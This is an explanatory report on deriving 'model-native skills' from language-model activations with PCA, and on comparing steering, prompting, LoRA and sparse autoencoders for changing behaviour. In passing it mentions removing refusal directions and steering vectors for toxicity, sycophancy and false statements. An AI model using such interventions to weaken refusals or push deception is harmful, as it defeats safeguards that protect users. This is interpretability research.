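# Model-native skills: deriving skills from a language model's activations and using them to change its behaviour

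## Skills, activations and the usual ways to change a model

A model-native skill is a reusable unit of behaviour that researchers find in a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. The more familiar approach to describing a model's skills starts from a list that people wrote beforehand, such as the subjects in a mathematics syllabus. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) introduced the term in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*. They argue that anyone who wants to change a particular model, by choosing its training data or by intervening while it runs, should derive the description of its skills from that same model.

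Their main example comes from mathematics. They ran 50,000 worked solutions through Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, recorded the activations, and looked for the directions along which the solutions differed most. The solutions at one end of the strongest direction were symbolic calculus, with long derivations that manipulate formulas to reach a closed expression. Those at the other end were conceptual reasoning about discrete objects such as graphs and coverings, where the argument depends on structure and involves little calculation. Nobody had specified this contrast in advance, and another model, GPT-5, wrote the description afterwards from the examples at the two extremes. A direction of this kind is called a skill direction, and its two ends are its poles.

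The two groups roughly correspond to calculus and combinatorics, but they also differ in method, with step-by-step derivation in one and structural argument in the other. Subject labels leave out this difference in method.

### Activations and directions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Llama3-8B is a transformer, the standard design for such models. A transformer first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and then passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in:

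h(next layer) = h + f(h, earlier tokens)

Here h is the token's current vector and f is the layer's computation. Within the layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feedforward network works on each token separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into scores for the next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In this report, an activation is usually the value of this vector for one token at one layer.

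Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. So we have no reason to expect the 500th number in an activation to mean anything by itself. Directions are more likely to be meaningful, and the dot product h·v measures how much of a direction v an activation h contains.

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. An early hint came from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" gives nearly the same vector as "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many later cases, including a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers strengthened that direction, the model wrote more about the bridge. *How Many Features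 Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a mathematical framework in which the number of features a model can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons.

The hypothesis does not always hold. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the days of the week form a circle, which needs two dimensions. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) showed in *Spokes, not a Ring* that this circle behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous ring. Lee and colleagues conclude that it only makes sense to ask whether the hypothesis holds for a given model, layer, feature and dataset. They also distinguish whether one can read a feature off the activations from whether the model uses it to produce its output, and only an intervention can establish the latter.

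### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering

A model's weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed, whereas the model computes its activations anew for each text. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) sorts the ways of adapting a trained model by whether they act on the input, the weights or the generation process.

Prompting changes a model's activations by adding text to its input, and leaves the weights unchanged. The added text can be an instruction, a few solved examples or a request to reason step by step. Its effect lasts as long as it remains in the context window, the stretch of text the model can take in at once. Prompting needs no training and works on models available only through a company's interface, but the added tokens take up space in the context window and the model has to process them again in each new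 conversation.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) acts on the weights. It continues training on example answers, lowering the loss

L = −Σ log P(next token | all tokens before it)

over the tokens of those answers, so that the model comes to give them a higher probability. The change applies to every later prompt and lasts until someone retrains the model or goes back to the old weights. It is also the expensive option. Somebody has to collect good answers (Kang and colleagues' larger runs used 25,000 solutions, with a limit of 8,000 tokens), and training has to compute how each weight affects the loss. There is a less visible cost too, because a model tuned for one domain may lose some of its generality, as Li, Liu and colleagues note in *SkillsBench* (2026).

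LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper form of fine-tuning. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains only a small addition:

W' = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. The change lasts while the addition is in place, and an operator can keep several additions for one model and swap them. LoRA still needs example answers and a training run. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how often the behaviour is wanted. For example, *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) describes a system that uses one trained LoRA module in place of a block of instructions that would otherwise be repeated in the prompt.

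Steering leaves both the prompt and the weights alone and changes the activations while the model generates. In its basic form it adds a vector at some layer:

h' = h + αv

The vector v sets the direction of the change and α, the steering strength, sets its size. The layers above then process h' as if the layers below had produced it. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* describes a simple way to compute v by running the model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate" and subtracting the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. With that vector added, the model continued a sentence that began with hatred by calling the other person beautiful.

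In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) use many pairs of prompts. Each pair contains the same request, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", with and without an instruction to answer in JSON (a structured data format). They compute the mean difference in activations at the last token and scale it to length one. Adding this vector at one layer, for every token, pushes the model towards JSON on new requests that never mention the format. To set α for each activation, they measure how far it falls short, along v, of the average for prompts with the instruction, and add that much. The "Love" minus "Hate" vector keeps its natural length while the JSON vector has length one, so a strength of 3 can mean very different interventions in the two papers.

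Both recipes require someone to choose the contrast first. Kang and colleagues' method, AutoSkill, obtains v without that choice.

Steering affects the model only while the vector is being added. It takes almost no extra computation, since it needs just one vector addition and no extra tokens in the context. Its strength can also be adjusted continuously, which a prompt does not allow. But the user needs access to the activations, which an ordinary commercial interface does not give, and has to find a layer and strength that work. Braun, reviewing earlier work, adds that high strengths degrade the text and that the same vector can help on one input and backfire on another. The inventors of the "Love" minus "Hate" recipe doubt that steering can teach a model a new skill. If they are right, steering can only draw out what the weights already make possible, and fine-tuning is still the tool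 for adding new skills.

### Pass@1 and Pass@8

To find out whether such a change has helped on mathematics, researchers sample answers from the model and check them. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight is. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. At p = 0.2, Pass@1 is 20% and Pass@8 is 83%.

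Comparing Pass@1 with Pass@8 shows how evenly a model's successes are spread over the problems. In Kang and colleagues' steering experiments on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, unsteered Llama3-8B has a Pass@1 of 41.4% and a Pass@8 of 71.0%. If every problem had the same 41.4% chance of being solved, Pass@8 would be almost 99%, so the model must solve some problems quite reliably and others hardly ever. An intervention that makes the answers more varied can raise Pass@8 without changing Pass@1, but this is of little use unless someone can check the eight answers and keep a correct one.

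### Skills defined from outside

Most work on the skills of language models has not started from activations. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) gave a statistical account that doesn't require a list of skills. They assume that a fixed set of skills exists, and that an unknown process draws a few at random and turns them into a piece of text that requires those skills to understand. The result is a graph with skills on one side, pieces of text on the other, and a line connecting each text to each skill it requires.

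Multiple-choice questions test whether a model understands a text. In one classic example, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the question is who "they" are. A model's competence at a skill is the share of questions it answers correctly on texts linked to that skill, and its competence at a combination of skills is the share it answers correctly on texts linked to all of them. Ten thousand skills would yield about 400 trillion combinations of four, far too many for training data to cover. Arora and Goyal use known scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and its data, to derive that competence at combinations should grow almost as fast as competence at single skills.

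In this theory, skills belong to language, so all models face the same skills and differ only in how well they perform them. Arora and Goyal remark that well-trained models have undoubtedly discovered many skills that nobody has named, but their theory does not require identifying those skills and provides no way to do so.

People who select training data have mostly categorised it by subject, such as algebra, number theory or probability, sometimes with levels of difficulty. Developers of agents, which are models that work through a task using tools, write skills as text. The common format comes from Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). A text skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, along with any scripts and reference files needed. SKILL.md holds a name, a short description and a procedure. The program that runs the agent shows the model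 only the names and descriptions at first, and loads a procedure when the model selects it. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement in four current agent programs, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

The library in *Skill Following* (2026) has eight text skills, which are written procedures for mathematics problems, each with instructions for when to apply it and how to check the result. Li and colleagues counted about two million text skills across public sources, and the median SKILL.md file among those they could download was about 1,200 tokens long. A text skill is a prompt, so it leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) warns that a text skill can mislead an agent when its assumptions do not match the task.

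A list of skills from outside the model can also fail to match it. Lee and colleagues describe a small model that researchers trained on records of Othello games. Simple linear classifiers applied to its activations could tell black pieces from white, as a spectator would label them, with only 62% to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy at the fourth layer reached 99%.

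The benefit of text skills varies between models. With the same agent program and the same skills, Li and colleagues measured a gain of 25.7 percentage points for GLM 5.1 and 4.1 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. This is weak evidence about how the two models are organised internally, since Gemini, the weaker model, may have been unable to carry out the procedures.

Kang and colleagues ran the same pool of mathematics solutions through Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model from Alibaba. In both models, the strongest direction has symbolic calculus at one pole. The opposite pole is conceptual discrete reasoning in Llama and proofs about strategies in combinatorial games in Qwen. Llama also has a direction that runs from rigorous work to speculative, ad hoc reasoning, with no clear counterpart in Qwen. A training set balanced along these directions would therefore differ between the two models,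 unlike one balanced by school subject.

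## How skills are derived from activations

Kang and colleagues argue that skills meant for intervention should meet three requirements. They should be compositional, so that simpler skills combine to describe complex behaviour; compact, so that a small set covers the variation in behaviour with little overlap; and grounded in the model, in a space that shapes its behaviour over many predictions. Kang and colleagues conclude that the description should be an orthogonal basis of the activation space, which is a set of directions at right angles to each other from which one can build any activation by adding the right amount of each.

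Human-written lists of skills meet these requirements poorly. Nobody can write down every skill, and written descriptions overlap so much that some researchers build pipelines to remove duplicates. But the requirements don't lead to an orthogonal basis as directly as the argument implies.

### The case for an orthogonal basis

Take composition first. If w₁, w₂, … are orthogonal directions of length one and μ is the mean activation, then any activation a equals

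a = μ + c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + …, with cₖ = (a − μ)·wₖ

This holds for every orthogonal basis, even a random one, so it isn't evidence that skills combine in the same way. Only an experiment can show whether adding a geometry direction and a proof direction produces geometric proofs.

On compactness, Kang and colleagues write that in an orthogonal basis "redundancy cannot arise by construction". But principal component analysis (PCA), which they use to find the basis, guarantees only that the amounts c₁ and c₂ are uncorrelated over the examples in the pool. They can still depend on each other. For example, Engels and colleagues found a circle of weekdays. PCA would give it two uncorrelated coordinates, but each coordinate would determine the size of the other. Orthogonality doesn't keep the list of directions short either, because a space with D dimensions has D orthogonal directions. The list is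 short only if a few directions hold most of the variance, which one has to measure.

For intervention, a larger problem is that orthogonal directions may not act independently, because the layers after the intervention are nonlinear and can mix them. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) tests this on directions that control whether a model refuses a request. Removing either of two orthogonal directions changed how strongly the activations expressed the other. The paper therefore defines a stricter property, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged in all the layers considered. PCA does not enforce this property.

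Orthogonality helps somewhat. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) bounds the error from changing a single feature in a model's activations, and in its numerical example the error falls as the features get closer to orthogonal. But PCA produces orthogonal components even when the model's own patterns aren't orthogonal. If two patterns lie 60 degrees apart, at most one of them can be a principal component, and usually both components are mixtures of patterns.

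Everything the model writes passes through its activations, which helps meet the grounding requirement, but the components also depend on the pool of texts. The same Llama model run over legal contracts would give different directions. Kang and colleagues also found that training data selected using Llama3-8B's directions worked about as well for Qwen2.5-3B as data selected using Qwen's own, which counts against the idea that a skill list has to come from the model it will be used on.

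### AutoSkill step by step

AutoSkill turns a pool of texts into ranked directions in six steps.

1. Run each text through the model and record the activation h at every layer for every token. Join the layers into one long vector per token, v = [h⁽¹⁾, h⁽²⁾, …, h⁽ᴸ⁾]. Llama3-8B has 32 layers of 4,096 numbers, so v has 131,072.
2. Reduce each text to a single vector a. For worked solutions, which Kang and colleagues call traces, take the average of v over the tokens. For refusal, take only the token at which the model begins its answer, because the decision to comply or refuse happens largely there.
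3. Stack the vectors into a matrix with one row per text, and subtract the mean μ from every row.
4. Run PCA. In practice this means factoring the centred matrix as UΣWᵀ. The columns of W are the directions w₁, w₂, …, and the share of variance along wₖ is σₖ² / Σσᵣ², where the σ are the diagonal entries of Σ.
5. Score each text along each direction by cosine similarity, s = a·w / (|a||w|).
6. Give the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring texts to GPT-5 to describe the two poles.

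Averaging suits long solutions, where a habit such as symbolic manipulation is spread over thousands of tokens. But it loses the order of the steps, so a solution with a guess followed by a proof may have a similar average to one with the proof first.

Joining all the layers gives some more weight than others. Kang and colleagues report that the part of each direction that belongs to a given layer gets steadily longer with depth. They also recomputed the directions from the top, middle or bottom layers alone. The results mostly matched the directions from all layers, though less closely for the middle layers. So the choice of layers probably matters less here than in ordinary steering, where people search for a single layer that works.

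The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so w and −w are equally valid. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, flips the vector if the labelled positive examples fall on its negative side. AutoSkill has no labels and keeps both poles. Symbolic calculus is the positive pole of Llama's first direction and the negative pole of Qwen's. Kang and colleagues offer this as one piece of evidence that the models differ, but because the sign is arbitrary, only the difference in what lies at the opposite pole counts.

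### A worked example

Suppose a model's activations had just two numbers, and four traces gave (4,1), (3,2), (1,4) and (0,5). Their mean is (2,3). Subtracting it leaves (2,−2), (1,−1), (−1,1) and (−2,2), which all lie on one line. The covariance matrix is

[ 2.5  −2.5 ]
[ −2.5  2.5 ]

and its leading eigenvector is w₁ = (1,−1)/√2, or about (0.71, −0.71). The variance along w₁ is 5, and along the perpendicular direction (1,1)/√2 it is zero, so a single direction accounts for everything. If the first number happened to be large for calculus and the second for combinatorics, w₁ would be a calculus-against-combinatorics direction, with the first trace at one pole and the fourth at the other.

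There are several ways to score the traces along w₁:

| Trace | Position, (a − μ)·w₁ | Cosine after centring | Cosine as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,1) | 2.83 | 1 | 0.51 |
| (3,2) | 1.41 | 1 | 0.20 |
| (1,4) | −1.41 | −1 | −0.51 |
| (0,5) | −2.83 | −1 | −0.71 |

The last column uses the formula as Kang and colleagues print it, with the raw activation a, even though the directions come from centred data. For the first trace it gives (4 − 1)/(√2 × √17) = 0.51. The four traces rank in the same order as they do by position, but zero no longer marks the average. The mean activation (2,3) scores −0.20, and a trace at (2.4, 2.6), which is on the calculus side of the mean, scores slightly below zero.

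This shift doesn't change how the traces rank, but dividing by the length of a raw activation can. For example, with w₁ fixed, a new trace at (10,7) has position 2.83, level with (4,1) and twice as far out as (3,2). Its printed score is only 0.17, below that of (3,2), because its activation is so long. The two rankings are guaranteed to match only if all activations have the same length. A mismatch can affect AutoSkill both when it reads the poles and when it chooses training examples, because it uses the score for both. Centring the cosine wouldn't fix the toy case, since every trace would then score 1 or −1. The plain position in the second column avoids both problems.

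### What the largest components reflect

PCA orders directions by variance, so AutoSkill's list is useful only if directions with large variance are important. In Kang and colleagues' mathematics traces, the first five to ten directions account for more than 90% of the variance, which they interpret as a sign that a few reasoning skills underlie all the traces. But such concentration is common. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 components account for 40% to 90% of the variance of single-token activations across six models. Averaging over a whole trace should concentrate the variance further, because differences between tokens cancel out.

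Some of the concentration can also come from massive activations, the enormous values that a few dimensions of a transformer take on at a few tokens, often the first one. Much of the model's attention then goes to those tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that the first principal component of the middle layer holds 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the ten models examined. In Llama-3.1-8B, that share drops from 97% to 3% when the first token is left out, provided the text begins with the usual start marker. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it stays near 99.7% without the first token.

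AutoSkill's average, as printed, happens to skip the first token, which should protect it from outliers in Llama. It is less clear whether it is protected in Qwen. Kang and colleagues used the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, and averaging dilutes the outliers, but a direction could still partly measure the fraction of a solution's tokens that have them. The poles that GPT-5 described for Qwen look mathematical, which suggests that the directions also measure something else.

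Delisle and Tan also tested what the first component does. They replaced each token's value along it with the overall average, and the loss of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 2.60 to 4.61 nats per token. Doing the same to a random direction changed almost nothing. But when they used the average for the token's position in the text, the loss went back to 2.60. The model needs a large value in the right place, and the value has next to nothing to do with what the text is about. So a direction can have both the largest variance and a very large effect and still be nothing like a skill. (In Qwen the position average repaired only part of the damage, from 8.44 down to 4.44.)

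Conversely, an important computation can account for little of the variance in activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two features, one simple and one highly nonlinear. The network classified new inputs correctly by both features, but in the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one for about 5%. As a result, the leading components separated the inputs cleanly by the simple feature and hardly at all by the nonlinear one. Part of the reason is that networks learn simple features first. Training the network on the nonlinear feature first narrowed the gap.

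If reasoning skills behave like this, PCA would favour the easy and common ones. There is some support for this concern in language models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured, on eight tasks, how much variance lies along a direction that separates true from false statements. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, and in six of the eight tasks a perpendicular direction held more.

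In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) projected GPT-2's activations in blocks 3 to 8 onto their eight largest components. These kept about 95% of the variance, yet perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) rose from 47 to 3,441. Even with 256 components and 99.9% of the variance, it was 145. This shows that discarding the small components damages the model, but it is weaker evidence that the large ones are unimportant. Delisle and Tan found that nearly all of GPT-2's variance comes from the first token, so the eight components may have kept very little of what distinguishes the other tokens from one another. Salfati also reports that the output is about equally sensitive to a small change in any direction. The paper defines importance as variance times sensitivity, which would make the large components the most important.

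*From Stories to Features* (2026) provides evidence in PCA's favour. It compares about 1,000 directions in each block and finds that the middle feedforward layers better preserve those with more variance, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.88.

The best case for reading a principal component as a unit of behaviour comes from work on personas. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and ran PCA on the average activation for each role. The first component ran from fantastical characters to roles that resemble an AI assistant, and the roles' positions along it were almost identical in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Agreement fell quickly on the next two components. On the second, Qwen and Llama still correlated at 0.89, but Gemma's correlation with either was no higher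 than 0.61. On the third, Qwen and Llama correlated at only 0.56.

Lu and colleagues' set-up differs from AutoSkill's in a way that probably matters. Each of their data points averages over many answers to the same 240 questions, so differences in subject and wording largely cancel and the role remains. AutoSkill averages within a single solution, so its data points differ in subject, length, format and method all at once. Even so, Lu and colleagues recommend using a contrast vector (the average assistant activation minus the average role activation) instead of the first component, because the first component may not mean the same thing in another model.

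Two smaller observations suggest the same mixing. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing the top component at one layer of LLaMA-7B-Chat mainly changed the format of the answer, while the second and third components had more to do with drawing a conclusion from the reasoning. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) translates the top ten components from a study of flattery into the words they make more likely. One end gave analytical words such as "rationale", and the other gave words of agreement mixed with unrelated fragments of program code.

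### Other ways to derive a direction

Most steering work starts from a behaviour that someone has already named. The standard recipe is the difference of means that Stolfo and colleagues used for their JSON vector. Over N contrast pairs, each with a text x⁺ that shows the behaviour and a text x⁻ that does not, it is

v = (1/N) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) estimates such vectors for toxicity, sycophancy and two kinds of false statement, using 128 pairs for each. Another method fits a logistic regression that predicts the label from the activation, P(behaviour) = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))), and uses its weights w as the direction. A third, the recursive feature machine, is a kernel method that repeatedly reweights the directions to which its predictions are most sensitive. All of these methods need labelled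 examples. The versions of PCA in *EasySteer* need them too, so using PCA does not by itself remove the need to specify a target behaviour. One of these versions runs PCA on the differences h(x⁺) − h(x⁻).

Function vectors, which Todd and co-authors introduced in 2023, start from a task shown by example. One writes prompts containing, say, several words each followed by its antonym, and records the average output of every attention head (one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) at the last token. Next, one inserts each head's average into prompts with scrambled examples and keeps the set A of heads that most raise the probability of the right answer. The function vector is their sum:

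v = Σ (average output of head j), over the heads j in A

Nobody has to supply a contrasting behaviour or describe the task in words, but someone does have to choose the task.

Michaud and co-authors, in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), look for skills without specifying them in advance. For each next-token prediction that the model already makes well, they compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the weights. They then cluster the predictions by the cosine similarity of their gradients, gᵢ·gⱼ / (|gᵢ||gⱼ|). Training on any prediction in a cluster would change the weights in a similar way, which suggests that the predictions rely on the same mechanism. One cluster, for example, contains predictions of the next number in a numbered list. The method produces groups of predictions rather than directions in activation space, so it gives no vector to add to the activations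 during steering.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the main rival to PCA for finding directions without labels, including in later studies of reasoning. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few learned directions:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ, with most z equal to zero

An encoder computes the amounts z from x, and training adjusts the encoder and the directions d to make |x − x̂|² small. In the TopK version, the encoder keeps only the k largest amounts and sets the rest to zero. Delisle and Tan use k = 64 and four times as many features as the activation has dimensions, which gives 3,072 features for GPT-2. With more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be orthogonal. Kang and colleagues see SAEs and PCA on whole traces as opposites, because an SAE breaks single tokens into many narrow features, such as "part of a surname", while PCA summarises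 long texts by a few broad ones.

| Route | What someone supplies | What comes out | Target named in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast pairs | Texts with and without a behaviour | One direction | Yes |
| Function vectors | Prompts that show a task | One vector | Yes |
| Gradient clusters | Ordinary text | Groups of predictions | No |
| SAE | A large sample of activations | Thousands of features | No |
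| AutoSkill | A pool of similar texts | A few ranked directions | No |

In the last three rows, people still make important choices. They pick the pool, and after the skills are discovered, they pick which ones to use.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) points out that SAEs are also biased towards high-variance features, because their squared-error loss rewards reconstructing those features first. In an extreme case, Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

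### Whether the directions are unique

PCA gives the same directions, up to sign, each time it is run on the same activations, as long as no two components have equal variance. SAEs generally give different features on each run because they start from random weights. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work in which about 70% of features differed between runs on Llama-3-8B. They also found that the features that ought to be most reproducible, those whose removal did the most damage to the model, were less reproducible than features picked at random. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features by this measure had no match in another run, compared with 27 of 50 random features.

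They trace this to the first component. Suppose it points along (1, 0) and the SAE has to produce (1.2, 0). It can use one feature along (1, 0) with amount 1.2, or two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) with amount 1 each, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK does not favour either solution, so different runs settle on different sets. A penalty on the total amount favours the single feature, since 1.2 is less than 2. For GPT-2, adding such a penalty raised the share of top-50 features that recur across runs from 6.4% to 94.9%. Removing the first component before training had a similar effect in the affected models. Among all features, however, the share that recurs stayed between 44% and 68%, so many SAE features still depend on the run.

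A repeatable procedure can still miss the direction that the model uses, if there is a single such direction at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour cannot single one out. For small changes, steering shifts the output scores o roughly linearly:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and so does v plus any multiple of v₀. The algebra is sound, but J changes from prompt to prompt, and v₀ would have to vanish for all of them. To estimate how much room there is, Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the dimensions in which activations vary over 200 prompts, and found about 60 of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Two hundred activations can't span more than 200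 dimensions in any case, and directions in which activations rarely vary may still affect the output. They acknowledge that they have not shown the two spaces to coincide.

Their experiments also gave mixed results. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length one to v barely changed how classifiers scored the text for traits such as politeness. In a second test, they made the added vector as long as v and measured how much the model's raw next-token scores changed. The added vector changed those scores about as much as steering itself had in Qwen2.5-3B, and between 54% and 84% as much in Llama. So the outputs were clearly different, even if the classifiers didn't detect it.

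Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared difference-of-means vectors with first principal components computed from the same pairs. The cosine between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but the classifier scores differed little. For sentiment in Llama, two vectors pointing in largely opposite directions gave similar results. Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret this as evidence that many directions can have the same effect. The results would also be similar if neither vector changed the sentiment score much.

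*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that successful steering does not identify a direction. Its method keeps the direction d fixed and learns how strongly to apply it to each token, by setting the strength α = c·[h, 1], where c is a trained vector. On several of the 11 tasks, this worked even when d was random, though usually less well than when d came from labelled prompts. The trained c presumably supplies the information that a random d lacks, since it has one number for every dimension of the activation.

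Hsu and colleagues then used directions to detect whether a prompt contains a given concept. Directions learned by fine-tuning, with LoRA or a related method, steered well but detected concepts only slightly better than random directions. Directions from labelled prompts did both well. Testing a skill direction for both abilities is more demanding than testing steering alone. Activations should score high along the direction when the skill is present, and pushing them along it should bring the skill out. AutoSkill's scoring step provides a way to run the detection test on solutions that were not used to find the directions.

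## What the derived skills describe

Kang and colleagues took their 50,000 traces from the mathematics part of Llama-Nemotron, a collection of worked solutions for training reasoning models. Larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B wrote these solutions, so the directions describe how other models' work varies as Llama3-8B represents it. This makes them suitable for choosing training data, since Llama would learn from those same traces. They are a less direct guide to what Llama does when it solves a problem itself, which would require running PCA on solutions that Llama wrote.

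### Directions in Llama and Qwen

GPT-5 described ten directions for Llama and five for Qwen. These are Kang and colleagues' short labels for most of them:

| Model | Direction | Positive pole | Negative pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 1 | Symbolic calculus derivations | Conceptual discrete reasoning |
| Llama3-8B | 2 | Elementary numeric computation | Advanced theoretical analysis |
| Llama3-8B | 3 | Short arithmetic answers | Long rigorous proofs |
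| Llama3-8B | 5 | Advanced, exploratory, long | Basic algebra, direct solutions |
| Llama3-8B | 7 | Abstract algebraic structures | Calculus function analysis |
| Llama3-8B | 8 | Rigorous, well-posed higher maths | Speculative, ad hoc reasoning |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1 | Combinatorial strategy proofs | Symbolic calculus computations |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2 | Elementary numeric computation | Abstract theorem reasoning |
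| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | Abstract proof arguments | Concrete numeric, geometry |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4 | Elementary numeric calculations | Exploratory geometric proofs |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5 | Closed-form symbolic algebra | Numerical iterative analysis |

The second direction is nearly the same in Llama and Qwen. GPT-5's longer descriptions put elementary number theory at one end and advanced analysis at the other, and both descriptions mention the Paley–Wiener theorem, a result about Fourier transforms. Llama's third direction resembles Qwen's fourth. Both run from short routine calculations to long proofs, although Qwen's proofs are mostly geometric. The models differ most clearly in what lies opposite calculus on the first direction.

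This may not reflect a real difference in how the two models organise mathematics. PCA separates two directions reliably only if they hold clearly different amounts of variance. When the amounts are close, a small change in the activations can rotate both directions within the same plane, so their labels change even though the plane stays the same. Since both models processed the same traces, one could test whether a weighted sum of the traces' scores on Llama's ten directions predicts their scores on Qwen's first direction. If it does, the models share a space and differ only in the axes PCA produces for it. Kang and colleagues found that Llama's directions were about as good as Qwen's own for choosing Qwen's training data, which suggests that the overlap is considerable.

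### How GPT-5 arrives at a label

GPT-5 receives two groups of traces and a prompt that calls them contrastive and asks for the main differences. It would probably find a contrast for a random direction too, since any two groups of mathematics problems differ in some way. The prompt also includes sample answers, such as "Natural language analysis vs. symbolic derivations", and Kang and colleagues elsewhere describe the first direction in almost the same words. A better test would leave out the samples and have GPT-5 label some random directions for comparison.

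A single trace can also fit many labels. In Kang and colleagues' example for the calculus pole, the solver evaluates an integral by substitution, differentiates the result to check it, finds an apparent mismatch and goes back over the steps. The trace could have scored high because it is about calculus, because it is long, because it contains many symbols or because the solver checks its work.

The short labels lose further information. For the negative pole of Llama's eighth direction, GPT-5 reported that the problems were largely underspecified, with missing data or expressions, and that the solutions often relied on guesses. The label in Kang and colleagues' table mentions the speculation but not the missing data. This pole may therefore reflect faulty problems in the pool more than a way of reasoning, yet it gave the best training results of any Llama pole.

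The labels also overlap, which was one of the complaints about human-written skill lists. Calculus appears at a pole of Llama's first, seventh and ninth directions, and simple calculation at a pole of its second, third and tenth. Directions that are orthogonal in activation space can still look similar to someone reading the examples.

Delisle and Tan tested labels for SAE features by making predictions with them. One language model wrote a label for each feature from texts that activated it, and a second model used the label to predict which held-out texts would activate the feature. The score is the chance that a text that activates the feature ranks above one that doesn't, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the 100 most important features of an ordinary SAE on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the average score was 0.551 when a Qwen model wrote the labels and a Mistral model made the predictions,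 and 0.669 with the roles swapped. Removing the first principal component before training the SAE raised these averages to 0.732 and 0.743.

A fluent explanation can be barely better than a guess. One could test an AutoSkill label by giving a second model only that label and asking which of two unseen traces scores higher. Using pairs from the middle of the range of scores, rather than the extremes, would make the test harder and more informative.

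### What 90% of the variance means

The high share of variance in the first five to ten directions could come from a small set of reasoning skills, as Kang and colleagues believe, or from averaging the activations. But averaging doesn't always concentrate the variance in so few directions. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgements about harmful prompts, averaged the final-layer activations of Qwen3-4B over each prompt. The first 42 components explained 64% of the variance, and the first 119 explained 95%.

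This contrast does not isolate reasoning, though. The mathematics traces come from a few models that write in similar ways, and they are much longer than the prompts, so averaging removes more of their random variation. The results also depend on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that the first component held 93% to 94% of the variance of single-token activations at two earlier layers but only 11% at the last.

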